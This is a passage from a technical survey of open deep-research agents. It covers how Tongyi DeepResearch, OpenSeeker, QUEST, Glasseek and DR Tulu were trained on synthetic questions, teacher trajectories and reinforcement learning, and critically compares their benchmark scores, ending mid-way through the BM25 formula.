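Hugging Face was one of several groups building open scaffolds at the time. The Decoder also mentions versions by Jina AI, a search technology company, and by the developers David Zhang (dzhng) and Assaf Elovic (assafelovic). Zhang's program is called deep-research. Jannik (2025), in *The Agent Deep Dive*, examined its prompts, its searches and how it creates a report, and compared it with OpenAI's and Perplexity's products. Elovic developed GPT Researcher, which predates OpenAI's deep research. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, released its own scaffold. These projects used different libraries to browse the web and call language models, and Hugging Face planned to test them against one another.

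At least two of the early scaffolds became tools for testing newer models. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used Hugging Face's scaffold for all its main GAIA results. It also used smolagents to build a general-purpose agent that makes a new plan every four steps and can take up to 200 steps on a task. LangChain's scaffold was still in use in 2026, when *DRBench Pro* used it in its tests.

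## Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, a trained agent with public weights

The Hugging Face team imitated OpenAI's scaffold in a day but did not train a model. Alibaba's research group, Tongyi Lab, trained one for long web searches and released it on 17 September 2025 as Tongyi DeepResearch, which anyone can download. In Alibaba's own tests, the agent scored higher than OpenAI's deep research on Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA, and lower on BrowseComp.

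The lab had developed its method in public over the preceding months. Hugging Face dates three of the earlier papers to 28 May, 3 July and 20 July 2025. The May paper, *WebDancer* (2025), set out the basic sequence: make browsing questions, collect trajectories that answer them, fine-tune a model on those trajectories, then improve it with reinforcement learning. In July, *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) turned to questions that are extremely hard for people, and *WebShaper* (2025) used set theory to describe search questions so a program could control their structure and difficulty. Alibaba also published weights for these earlier agents, including Alibaba-NLP's *WebDancer 32B*. Tongyi DeepResearch kept *WebDancer*'s sequence and added a long training stage before it.

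### Mid-training on synthetic investigations

Tongyi Lab started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an existing Alibaba model. "Base" means that the model had learned to continue text but had not received the further training that produces a chatbot. The model has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token. A computer that runs it must hold all the parameters in memory, but each token takes far less computation than in a model of the same size that uses every parameter. The lower computation per token matters for an agent that may process more than 100,000 tokens on one question.

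Most developers of research agents go straight from a general model to fine-tuning. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, this leaves the model too much to learn during fine-tuning. A general model is trained mostly on ordinary web text, which contains few research-level questions and few records of an agent looking for answers. During fine-tuning, it then has to learn to act as an agent and to behave as its developers want at the same time, and the two goals can conflict.

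The lab therefore added a stage called "agentic mid-training", in which the model trained on large amounts of synthetic agent data by predicting the next token, as in ordinary pre-training. The lab first limited texts to 32,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 128,000 and added many records longer than 64,000 tokens. It also mixed in a little general text to preserve the model's general language ability.

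Other language models wrote much of this data, and the lab generated separate examples for different parts of an agent's work:

- For planning, open models broke a question into parts and proposed a first action. The lab knew which facts each question rested on, so it could discard plans that did not fit them.
- For reasoning, a large model received a question with the relevant facts and wrote out the steps to an answer. The lab filtered the results by length and by whether the answers agreed.
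- For decisions, the lab took existing trajectories, explored what else the agent could have done at each step, and rewrote the trajectory as a series of choices among these options.
- For general tool use, a program built simulated databases that an agent could read and change.

Much of this needed no web access. In what the lab calls a "prior world" environment, a model writes out a trajectory from its existing knowledge, without real search results. This avoids search fees, but no outside source corrects the model if it generates something false.

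The case for mid-training is plausible, but the technical report includes no comparison with an agent trained without it, so it is hard to know how much this stage contributed to the final performance.

### Imitating open models

After mid-training, the model learned to imitate complete investigations. The lab used a program to generate difficult questions with known answers, and had "high-performing open-source models", which it does not name, work through them with tools. It kept only the trajectories that passed a strict filter. This is distillation from models with public weights, so OpenAI could not have prevented it by refusing to sell Alibaba access to its models.

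More than 20% of the examples exceeded 32,000 tokens and involved over ten tool calls. The lab began with examples of less than 40,000 tokens, then used ones of up to 128,000. It also mixed two formats, which match the two ways the finished agent can work. In one, the model reads the full record before each step. In the other, it reads a short running report and the result of the latest action.

Tongyi Lab regards imitation as a starting point. A model that only copies examples tends to reproduce their form without exploring other ways to solve a problem. The lab relies on reinforcement learning for that exploration.

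### From reward to advantage

Each round of reinforcement learning begins with a question whose answer the trainers know. The model makes several separate attempts to answer it, each a full investigation with its own searches. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The model gets no extra reward for using the right format, because it has already learned the format by imitation.

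The training program then calculates the "advantage" of each attempt, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

Here Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and G is the number of attempts. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so the advantages are

- for each successful attempt, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75;
- for each failed attempt, 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

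The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the thoughts and actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failed attempts less likely. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 0.875, so a rare success on a hard question has a stronger effect. If all eight had succeeded, or all eight had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

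The lab uses a slight variant of this formula, called "leave-one-out", which compares each attempt with the average of the others. In the example, a success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 and a failure has 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. Both are 8/7 of the earlier values, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so if a successful investigation includes a pointless search, training makes that search more likely too. Over many attempts, useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, and most of these errors should cancel out. But a model that reaches the right answer by a lucky guess still gets a reward of 1.

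Tongyi Lab had the fine-tuned model attempt each question several times and removed those it always or never answered correctly, because such questions are useless for this kind of training. As the model improved, more questions became too easy. A separate process kept testing newer versions of the model on the whole collection and set aside questions that the model had begun to answer correctly some of the time. When progress stalled, or after a certain number of steps, the lab replaced the mastered questions with these harder ones.

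The lab also left some failed attempts out of training, such as those that reached the length limit before giving an answer. In early experiments, including every failed attempt made training unstable and could eventually cause the model's behaviour to collapse.

OpenAI also rewarded open-ended responses that satisfied a rubric. Alibaba's reward depends only on a final answer that can be checked, so it doesn't directly train the model to write clear or well-supported reports. Tongyi Lab says it is still working on making reports more faithful.

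### A copy of Wikipedia as a test site

Reinforcement learning on the live web is expensive and unreliable. Search services charge for each request and limit how many an agent can make per second. Pages change or fail to load. When an attempt fails, the trainers may not be able to tell whether the model made a bad choice or a tool broke.

For its experiments, Tongyi Lab built an offline substitute for the web from the 2024 version of Wikipedia, with local search tools and questions written for that collection. The content stays fixed, so researchers can change one part of the training and see whether the reward rises faster. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* compares this setup to a wind tunnel.

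The reward rose along a similar curve in the simulation and on the real web. This suggests the simulation is useful for testing training methods, but it doesn't show that an agent trained only there would do well on the real web. The simulation's Wikipedia data covers far less than the web, and the lab acknowledges a gap between simulated and real conditions. It used the real web for the final training.

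The lab placed a layer of software between the model and the real tools to make the tools more reliable. It limited the rate of requests, stored earlier results, retried failed calls and switched to a backup search service when necessary. Separate servers ran the model and the tools, so many attempts could proceed at once without waiting for the slowest.

The last stage of the pipeline, model merging, involved no further training. The lab took several versions of the model that shared the same base but had different strengths, and averaged their parameters:

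θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₖθₖ

Here each θ stands for all the parameters of one version, and the weights α add up to 1. If a parameter is 0.2 in one version and 0.6 in another, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the merged value is 0.3. Averaging billions of parameters this way often produces a working model when the versions have a common origin. Tongyi Lab found that the merged model did nearly as well as the best version in each area of strength. It did not publish the weights α or the number of versions.

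### Working from a running report

In the ordinary ReAct loop, the trained agent keeps all its earlier thoughts, actions and results in context, up to 128,000 tokens. If it made all 128 permitted tool calls, it would have on average only about 1,000 tokens for each thought, action and result combined, and a single web page can easily be longer than that. The page-reading tool helps by extracting only the relevant information, but a long search can still fill the context.

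The alternative, which the lab calls context management, keeps the amount of text roughly constant. After each action, the model updates a report on what it has found so far, then writes its next thought and action. The lab expresses this as

(Sₜ, τₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ~ π(· | Sₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ)

where S is the running report and, as in the formula for the ordinary loop, τ is a thought, a an action, o an observation and π the model's policy. The model also sees the original question throughout. The earlier thoughts, actions and observations disappear.

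On the cavalry question described earlier, the report might record the officer's name, his regiment and the pages that confirmed them, and note that the exchange in the 1930s is still missing. The next step needs only this summary and the latest search result, however many searches came before.

The method also forces the model to decide regularly what it has learned. But the agent loses any detail it leaves out of the report, unless it happens to find that detail again. A mistake in the report may also persist, because the model no longer has the page that would correct it.

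### Heavy Mode

The running reports also make it practical to combine several agents. In Heavy Mode, several copies of the agent investigate the same question in parallel, and may use different tools and lines of reasoning. Each produces a report and an answer, and another model reads them all and writes a final answer. The full records of just two or three agents could exceed that model's context limit.

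Heavy Mode's final model uses more information than a simple vote, so it can choose a minority answer if the report behind it contains better evidence. OpenAI's 64-run vote on GAIA did not take into account the reasons behind each answer.

Heavy Mode raised Tongyi DeepResearch's BrowseComp score from 43.4% to 58.3%. In ordinary use, at least one of three attempts was correct on 59.64% of the questions. The final model therefore seems to be good at recognising a correct answer when one of the agents finds it. However, the technical report does not give the number of agents, so the two figures may reflect different numbers of attempts. Heavy Mode is also more expensive to run, since each extra agent carries out another investigation.

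### The scores against OpenAI's

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* gives the scores below, in per cent. Tongyi Lab ran these tests on 16 September 2025 and averaged three ordinary runs. BrowseComp-ZH is a separate set of 289 questions that test browsing in Chinese.

| Benchmark | Tongyi, one agent | Tongyi, Heavy Mode | OpenAI deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.9 | 38.3 | 26.6 |
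| GAIA | 70.9 | not reported | 67.4 |
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 58.3 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 46.7 | 58.1 | 42.9 |

The 6.3-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam compares scores on different sets of questions. Alibaba used the 2,154 text-only questions, while OpenAI used the earlier, larger version of the exam. OpenAI's 26.6% appears to include questions with images, because deep research could process images and OpenAI's results table marks o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but not deep research, as tested only on text questions.

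Text questions make up about 86% of the final exam's 2,500 questions. If the share was the same in the earlier version, and deep research failed every question with an image, its score on the text questions would have been 26.6 / 0.86 ≈ 31%. That is still below Alibaba's 32.9%, so the images alone probably don't explain the lead. But the exam's makers also changed the set of questions between the two tests, and nobody can tell from the published figures what effect that had.

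Alibaba's agent leads by 3.5 points on GAIA, or about six of 166 questions, which is too few to establish that it is better. Alibaba also doesn't describe any measure like OpenAI's blocking of sites with leaked answers. Alibaba's own language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether the answers were correct.

OpenAI's 8.1-point lead on BrowseComp is more reliable. It corresponds to about 103 of the 1,266 questions, and the 95% margin of error for the difference between two such scores is only about 3.9 points. Heavy Mode scores higher than OpenAI's product, but it uses several agents against OpenAI's one. A single Alibaba agent seems to have roughly matched OpenAI's product on GAIA and been clearly weaker at finding obscure facts on the web.

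The comparison with other open models is better evidence of what the training achieved. In Tongyi Lab's table, general models running in the ordinary ReAct loop scored 30.0% (DeepSeek-V3.1), 26.4% (GLM-4.5) and 14.1% (Kimi K2) on BrowseComp, and all three are much larger than Alibaba's model. Training for research evidently made up for a large difference in size. However, the table has no score for the original Qwen model in the same loop, so it does not show how much the training improved that model.

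The agent's BrowseComp score also rose steadily as it was given more turns and a longer context window. OpenAI had reported a similar pattern when it launched deep research, which passed more expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls.

VentureBeat's *The DeepSeek moment for AI agents is here* reports that in a test of legal research, Alibaba's agent scored 64.26 for the quality of its case citations, compared with 57.56 for OpenAI's agent and 40.43 for Anthropic's. Alibaba's agent was only slightly ahead on the accuracy of its key points. These results are encouraging, but they cover a single field, and an agent that cites cases well may do worse on topics with less orderly sources.

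### What Alibaba released

Anyone can download the model from Hugging Face or ModelScope, a similar Chinese site. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows people to change the model and use it in commercial products. Within days, the model was also available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many developers, so users did not need their own hardware. McConnon reports in *Deep research on a dime*, an article for IBM, that the model topped Hugging Face's list of most-downloaded models.

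*DeepResearch*, Tongyi Lab's instruction page for the code, explains how to install the agent, run it on a file of questions and score the answers. The release includes the prompts, the tools, and scripts for reproducing the published results, but not the training data, and the page mentions no training code. The page for the lab's earlier agents links to a question set from the WebShaper project, but the newer page lists nothing comparable for Tongyi DeepResearch.

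The training data of the underlying Qwen model is also partly secret. The *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which studies large AI models, gives Alibaba no credit for disclosing its web crawling because the company provides no information about it. An outsider trying to repeat the process would therefore have to start with the existing base model and recreate the agent data.

The standard setup for running a downloaded copy also requires accounts with Serper for searches, Jina for reading web pages, and Alibaba's Dashscope for parsing files, plus access to another language model for summarising pages. A user with some skill could replace any of these. Unlike OpenAI, Alibaba cannot see what people do with its agent when they run a copy on their own machines. The technical report describes no test of how the agent responds to dangerous requests.

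In October 2025 the lab wrote that it was working on a larger model and a "next-generation agent foundation model" for a wider range of tasks. A March 2026 copy of the instruction page still offered only the original 30-billion-parameter model and named no successor. The page also listed 18 related papers, on subjects such as summarising long records and browsing with images, so the lab had continued to publish methods.

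### Data, environment and algorithm

Tongyi Lab concludes from its reinforcement learning experiments that good data and a stable training environment matter more than the choice of algorithm.

The lab's choices are consistent with this. Its algorithm is a modified version of GRPO, a published method, and most of the changes also come from other people's papers. The lab says it made them for efficiency and stability, not novelty. One change, which may have had no effect, raises the upper limit on the ratio between a token's probability under the updated model and its probability under the version that produced the attempt. The lab always trained on attempts from the latest version, and it says this ratio then stays at 1.

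Still, the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* does not directly test the conclusion. Such a test would run different algorithms on the same questions, then run one algorithm on better and worse questions, and compare the differences. The report shows that the reward rose and training stayed stable, which one would expect if the lab were right, but also if the algorithm had contributed a great deal. The decision to ignore some failed attempts is also hard to classify. It prevented a collapse, so it clearly mattered, but it could count as a change to the algorithm or as a way of selecting better data.

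One experiment shows how much the choice of questions can affect an agent. The lab trained three versions, with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, on questions chosen to be moderately hard for the 64,000-token version. That version earned the highest reward, and its responses grew longer during training. The 32,000-token version learned to write shorter responses, probably because attempts that exceeded the limit earned no reward. All three versions used the same algorithm, and their results differed because the questions suited some versions better than others. This supports the lab's emphasis on data, though a different algorithm might have had an equally large effect.

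OpenSeeker offers some outside support for this, since Du and colleagues trained it without reinforcement learning. Good training examples can evidently improve a model a great deal before developers have to choose a reinforcement learning algorithm.

If Tongyi Lab is right, it published the less valuable part of its method, the formulas, and kept the questions, trajectories and training environment private. This gives Alibaba some protection against competitors who want to train a better agent, but probably not much. The technical report outlines how to generate the questions, the trajectories came from open models, and anyone can now use Tongyi DeepResearch to produce new trajectories.

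## University projects that published their training data

In 2026, smaller teams made and published the kind of training data that Tongyi Lab had kept private. Du and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University released OpenSeeker in March with all 11,700 of its training samples. In May, *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) described a family of agents with 2 to 35 billion parameters, and its team released the models, data and training scripts. Fifteen of the 19 authors were at Ohio State University and four at Amazon. In October, 17 authors at nine institutions published Glasseek.

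All three teams started from Alibaba's Qwen models and rebuilt only the agent training.

| | OpenSeeker | QUEST | Glasseek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 30 billion parameters | 35 billion | 9 billion |
| Training data | 11,700 samples | 8,161 tasks, plus 1.36 million mid-training exercises | 4,448 questions for fine-tuning |
| Training stages | Supervised fine-tuning | Mid-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
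| Model that produced the trajectories | Not named | Tongyi DeepResearch | Not named |

Two other projects from early 2026, OpenResearcher and REDSearcher, released data. According to Du and colleagues, OpenResearcher took most of its questions from existing public datasets and collected 96,000 samples in a simulated search environment. They report that REDSearcher published only part of its data. Companies were significantly involved in both projects.

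### Working backwards from the answer

An agent learns little about long searches from questions it can answer with one query, and paying people to write thousands of harder ones is expensive. All three teams instead had language models write the questions by starting from the answer and working backwards.

Pang and colleagues' account of Glasseek describes this process in the most detail. The example follows their steps, but the chess tournament and everyone connected with it are invented.

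A search agent starts with a broad field, such as chess, and narrows it to an uncommon but well-documented target. It might pick a 1962 tournament in the port of Varnholm. It then records what the question will be about (the number of players), the answer (14) and the pages that support the answer.

A second agent then writes "core" clues. Each must fit several candidates, but all of them together must fit only the target. "Henrik Aalto won the tournament" fits six events, and "the tournament took place in Varnholm" fits thirty, but only one event is on both lists. In symbols,

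C₁ ∩ C₂ = {t}, with |C₁| ≥ τ and |C₂| ≥ τ

where C₁ and C₂ are the two lists, t is the target and τ is the smallest number of candidates that a clue may leave. The agent also adds distractors, which are true but fit even more candidates. "Two players shared second place" is an example. A solver who starts from a distractor will spend many searches on the wrong events.

The names still make the question easy, so the agent replaces them with descriptions. Henrik Aalto becomes "a dentist whose brother designed a concert hall". Varnholm becomes "the port where the painter Elsa Brandt was born". The agent can then replace Elsa Brandt with "a painter who illustrated a book of sea charts". It continues building this tree of clues until the tree reaches a maximum depth or no recognisable names remain.

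Another agent turns part of the tree into a question: "A dentist won a chess tournament in the port where a painter who illustrated a book of sea charts was born. How many players took part?"

Next, one model checks the question by searching for a different event that also fits. It might find that another dentist won at Varnholm in 1971, when only 12 people played. A repair agent then restores a clue that the draft left out, such as the brother's concert hall. A strong model also has to solve the question from scratch and reach the answer, 14, with support from sources.

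Finally, a web agent that hasn't seen the answer attempts the question. If it succeeds in too few steps, the question has a shortcut. For example, a search for chess-playing dentists might lead straight to Aalto. The repair agent then makes that clue vaguer, and the checks start again. If the web agent fails, the question counts as hard, but it goes through another review in case it is faulty.

Solving such a question is much harder than writing it. Many dentists have won chess tournaments, and several painters may have illustrated sea charts, so a solver has to keep several candidates for each and look for the combination that fits. The program that wrote the question started with the target and didn't have to search for it. A team can therefore produce training questions that its own agent cannot yet answer.

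To generate OpenSeeker's questions, Du and colleagues started from a random web page, followed its links to a cluster of related pages, and extracted the people, places and things that connected them. A model wrote a question that required several of these connections, then replaced names with vague descriptions. The team kept the question only if a strong model failed to answer it from memory, which showed that it needed a search, and succeeded when given the extracted information, which showed that it could be answered by reasoning from that information. All the questions came from about 77 gigabytes of web text.

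The team released a second version in May, and its results suggest that harder training data can help considerably. Neurohive's summary, *OpenSeeker-v2*, lists three changes: larger clusters of pages, more tools for the agent, and the removal of samples that took too few steps. According to the paper *OpenSeeker-v2* (2026), the average trajectory grew from 46.97 to 64.67 steps. The new agent used the same base model, slightly fewer samples (10,600) and again no reinforcement learning. It scored 46.0% on BrowseComp, up from 29.5% for the first version and above Tongyi DeepResearch's 43.4%. The extra tools may have helped directly, but much of the gain probably came from the data. Neurohive lists the weights, training code and data-generation code as public, but does not mention the new dataset.

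The first OpenSeeker had already beaten Alibaba's agent on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, by 48.4% to 46.7%, but the difference was five questions out of 289, too few to show that OpenSeeker was better. On the English version, it scored 14 points lower in a test that used only 200 of the questions.

### Tasks with partial credit

Each OpenSeeker question has a single short answer. Xie and colleagues also wanted their agent to write reports, so they built each task around a rubric tree, a list of requirements divided into smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, took trending search terms from Google, browsed the web and wrote the requirements. For factual tasks, it then turned the requirements into a question, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a program to check the answer against each requirement. The filters kept 8,161 of 20,000 draft tasks. In a human audit of 200 tasks,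 at least 96% passed each check.

The tree allows a more detailed reward than Alibaba's 1 or 0. QUEST's reward during reinforcement learning is

R = 0.75 × s + 0.25 × s × f

where s is the score on the rubric and f is the share of citations that support their claims, leaving out any that the checker could not judge. If an answer to a factual task scores 0.8 on the rubric and half of its citations hold up, the reward is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. With perfect citations it would be 0.8. An answer that fails the whole task earns nothing, however good its citations are.

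QUEST reproduces the rubric-based part of OpenAI's training, which Alibaba left out. Reinforcement learning substantially improved QUEST's reports but slightly lowered its scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. Xie and colleagues suspect that training for readable reports weakened the model's general reasoning.

### Who produced the trajectories

Xie and colleagues trained QUEST to imitate the trajectories of a "teacher" model, Tongyi DeepResearch. The teacher attempted each task five times, and for factual tasks the team kept only trajectories that met every requirement. When the teacher failed a factual task, the team gave it the detailed results as a hint and had it try again. The 864 factual tasks that the teacher never completed became practice questions for reinforcement learning, so QUEST could learn from problems beyond its teacher's ability.

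QUEST learned to search from Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch. It did not fully match that agent at search, but with help from other models it produced better written answers. Xie and colleagues trained one version on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the same size and generation as the one Tongyi DeepResearch is built on. This version scored 28.6% against Tongyi DeepResearch's 16.7% on Mind2Web 2, a set of 120 tasks that require answers with citations, and 45.3% against 40.5% on DeepResearch Bench, which grades reports. On BrowseComp, it scored 37.0% against 43.4%.

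Several of those other models were closed, including Claude, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 polished the reports that QUEST was trained to imitate. GPT-5-mini extracted information from web pages and condensed the agent's record into notes when the record grew too long. These notes separate claims the agent has verified, claims that other sources contradict and claims that still need checking.

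The finished agent still calls GPT-5-mini for both jobs by default. Xie and colleagues recommend the small versions for private use in fields such as medicine and law, but a hospital that ran the 2-billion-parameter model on its own computer would still send the agent's notes to OpenAI under the default setup. GPT-5-mini's help may also explain part of the small model's surprisingly good results on factual questions. GPT-5-mini is probably not hard to replace, since DeepSeek V3.2, which has public weights, handled about 3% of the calls during reinforcement learning when GPT-5-mini was unavailable.

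Du and colleagues do not name the model that served as OpenSeeker's teacher, but they explain how they made the teacher's task easier. It saw the latest web page in full but only summaries of earlier ones, so it had less irrelevant text to process. They then trained OpenSeeker to take the same actions given all the original pages, which should teach it to ignore irrelevant text without the help of summaries.

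Du and colleagues wrote in a discussion on the paper's Hugging Face page that the summaries had raised the BrowseComp score of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, from 36 to 45. This suggests they may have used that model as the teacher, but they didn't say so. They couldn't afford to train a second agent on trajectories made without summaries, so nobody knows how much the summaries improved OpenSeeker itself.

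Pang and colleagues also do not name the teacher model behind Glasseek's training data, although they present transparency as one of its main aims. They say only that large language models helped to make the data, but the teacher may be named in the released code. The omission matters because about 86% of Glasseek's improvement on BrowseComp came from imitating the teacher's trajectories. In their tests, the original 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 18.3%. Fine-tuning on the trajectories raised this to 55.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.6%.

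An agent can also learn without a teacher model. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* describes ASearcher, an agent trained purely through reinforcement learning, with no commercial service used for its data or tools. It started from QwQ-32B, a model that had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Cutting off access to closed teacher models would therefore make replication harder but wouldn't stop it.

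### Learning from an attempt in pieces

Glasseek's agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one question. When the record of an attempt passes a set length, the model summarises it and continues from the summary. This splits the attempt into several pieces, and the reward, which comes only at the end, applies to all of them.

Pang and colleagues found that a standard way of training on these pieces distorts what the model learns, because it averages over the tokens in each piece and then adds the pieces together. If an attempt has pieces of 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 tokens, all three have the same total influence, so each token in the shortest piece counts six times as much as one in the longest. The attempt as a whole also counts three times as much as one that needed no summary.

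Their correction multiplies the advantage of each piece by its share of the attempt's length:

Aₖ = (Lₖ / L) × A

Here A is the advantage of the whole attempt, L is its length in tokens, and Lₖ is the length of piece k. The three pieces now have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1, and every token in the attempt counts equally.

The method also stores the exact text the model saw before each action, because training compares how likely the old and new versions of the model are to write the same tokens after that text. A fresh summary would change the text. The model gets no reward for writing the summaries.

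The team tested the 9-billion-parameter model with and without these changes. Scores are in per cent:

| Training | BrowseComp (200 questions) | BrowseComp-ZH | Seal-0 | xbench | GAIA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55.5 | 59.5 | 34.2 | 44.0 | 63.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without summaries | 47.0 | 51.2 | 41.4 | 47.0 | 66.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with summaries | 55.0 | 55.7 | 42.3 | 48.0 | 65.0 |
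| With summaries and the correction | 61.6 | 64.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 75.7 |

Seal-0 tests reasoning from unreliable search results, and xbench tests searching in Chinese. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the agent worse on both versions of BrowseComp, where searches are long and the search record often exceeded the model's context window. The agent regained most of the lost performance with summaries, but only the corrected method beat fine-tuning on every benchmark.

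Some of the individual gains could be due to chance. GAIA's text-only set has 103 questions, and a difference of 10.7 points is within the margin of error of about 12. But the correction improved all five scores, which makes a real effect likely. The test does not separate the effect of the new weights from the effects of the other changes to the training formula.

Glasseek's 61.6% on BrowseComp also depends on restarts. If the agent uses up its 500 turns without answering, it may discard everything and begin again, up to four times. It scored 54.5% on the first attempt. Pang and colleagues show how such a rule can raise a score without improving the agent. If an agent solves 40% of questions within the limit and runs out of turns on 20%, five restarts raise its expected score to

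0.4 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + 0.2⁴ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.50

The gap between ways of running the same agent was even wider for QUEST's largest model, which scored 45.5% with its structured notes and 64.6% when it instead cleared its record whenever the record filled up.

### What the training cost

Xie and colleagues trained QUEST's largest model on 32 H100 processors, Nvidia chips designed for data centres. Mid-training took about five days and supervised fine-tuning about one:

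32 × 24 × (5 + 1) ≈ 4,600 processor-hours

Reinforcement learning used another 32 H100s for 80 steps, but its duration is not reported. Pang and colleagues report about 240 processor-hours for fine-tuning Glasseek's 9-billion-parameter model and 1,536 for reinforcement learning, but do not name the type of processor. Du and colleagues give no figures for OpenSeeker.

These totals leave out the cost of making the data, which may be considerable. For QUEST, closed models drafted 20,000 tasks, and the teacher attempted the surviving ones several times, with up to 100 tool calls per attempt. The team stored search results and web pages to avoid paying for the same request twice.

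Published data removes most of this expense for the next team. A team can also apply an old recipe to a newer base model. When Xie and colleagues moved their recipe from the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a slightly larger Qwen3.5 model, the BrowseComp score rose from 37.0% to 45.5% and the GAIA score from 69.0% to 80.8%. If Glasseek's release is as complete as its makers say, anyone with 16 processors can repeat its fine-tuning, the stage that produced most of the improvement, in about 15 hours.

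## Ai2's DR Tulu and training without a commercial search engine

Developers trained most open research agents on questions with one short answer, and usually had them search the live web through paid services. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, tried to train agents without short-answer questions or paid search. It announced its first agent in *DR Tulu* (2025) on 18 November 2025 and trained it to write long reports with citations. DR Tulu 2 followed on 1 December 2026, and all its searches during training ran on a local search engine.

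### Criteria that change during training

A program can mark a short answer such as "14" by comparing it with the known answer, but it can't mark a report on migraine drugs that way because many different reports could be good. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, the conference version of the DR Tulu paper, argues that training on short answers therefore doesn't extend to realistic long tasks. OpenAI had already used rubrics for its open-ended tasks, and the QUEST team later did the same.

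The writer of a fixed rubric doesn't know what the agent's searches will turn up, so the rubric may omit the most important finding. And once the model has learned to meet every criterion, all its attempts at that question earn the same reward, so it stops learning from it.

DR Tulu's developers let the rubric change along with the model. According to DAIR.AI's summary *DR Tulu*, the training system writes new criteria at each step by comparing several attempts at the same question and using what their searches found.

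Suppose, for example, that a question asks whether a certain drug prevents migraine. The rubric at first requires a report to describe the drug, give the size of the main trial and state its result. Four attempts all do this, so each scores 1 and no attempt has an advantage. But one of them also found a second trial that failed to reproduce the result, so the system adds a criterion about the second trial. If the four criteria count equally, that attempt still scores 1 and the others now score 0.75. The average is 0.8125, and with a formula like Alibaba's the advantages are

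- for the attempt that found the second trial, 1 − 0.8125 = 0.1875;
- for each of the others, 0.75 − 0.8125 = −0.0625.

Training now makes the search for the second trial more likely, although nobody had thought of it when the question was written.

The method still depends on what the attempts find. If all four miss the second trial, no new criterion will cover it, and if all four rely on the same false web page, a new criterion might reward repeating the error. Rewards are also hard to compare over time because the rubric changes. A score of 0.8 late in training may reflect a better report than 0.8 at the start, so developers need separate, fixed benchmarks to measure progress.

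DR Tulu's instructions, printed in the paper *DR Tulu* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), require the model to mark the exact words of each non-trivial claim and attach the identifiers of the search snippets that support it. It may use only identifiers that its tools returned. This makes citations easier to check, because a grader can compare the marked words with the snippet. infoDOCKET's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence Releases Ai2 DR Tulu* (2025) lists three default tools: a Google search, a web page reader and a search that returns paragraphs from open-access research papers.

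The agent has 8 billion parameters and builds on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. *DR Tulu 8B*, Ai2's page accompanying the model, gives average scores over seven benchmarks. The original Qwen model scored 38.6 with Ai2's search tools, supervised fine-tuning raised this to 56.0, and reinforcement learning raised it to 63.7. Supervised fine-tuning produced 17.4 of the 25.1 points gained, or about 69%. The gain from reinforcement learning ranged from 0.4 points on one benchmark to 16 on another.

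The last 7.7 points measure the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole, which might have raised the score even with a fixed rubric. To isolate the effect of evolving rubrics, the developers trained another model from the same fine-tuned starting point without them. Anyone can download this model, *DR Tulu No RLER 8B* (2026), and compare it with the main one.

### Ten million searches

Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* estimates that one reinforcement learning run can generate about 10 million search queries, and that a single attempt often involves more than 100. Search fees for the original DR Tulu were around $5,000 per run.

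Many research groups could afford that. The limits on how fast a customer can search may be a bigger obstacle, and Ai2 says that search services, rather than computing power, become the bottleneck in training. In its own estimate of training speed on the live web, Ai2 assumes a limit of 300 requests per second. At that rate, 10 million queries take at least

10,000,000 / 300 ≈ 33,000 seconds

or a little over nine hours, and buying more processors doesn't shorten the wait. Outages and failed requests add to it.

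Alibaba had already used a local copy of Wikipedia for experiments, but did its final training on the live web. Ai2 wanted to run all of its reinforcement learning locally and to create suitable environments automatically. Its framework, DR-Anything, starts from a collection of documents and some "seeds", which can be names, facts, or documents that users have clicked on. From these it generates training questions, criteria for grading the answers, and a local search environment with stored pages and a search engine.

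Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2*, a French report on the release, adds that the stored pages include distractors, or pages the agent doesn't need. Without them, most pages in a small collection would help answer the questions, so almost any search would succeed. An agent trained on that collection would have little reason to learn to judge its search results.

The local search engine uses BM25, a long-established formula that ranks pages by the words they share with the query. In its usual form, the score of a page is the sum, over the words in the query, of

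IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / L̄))

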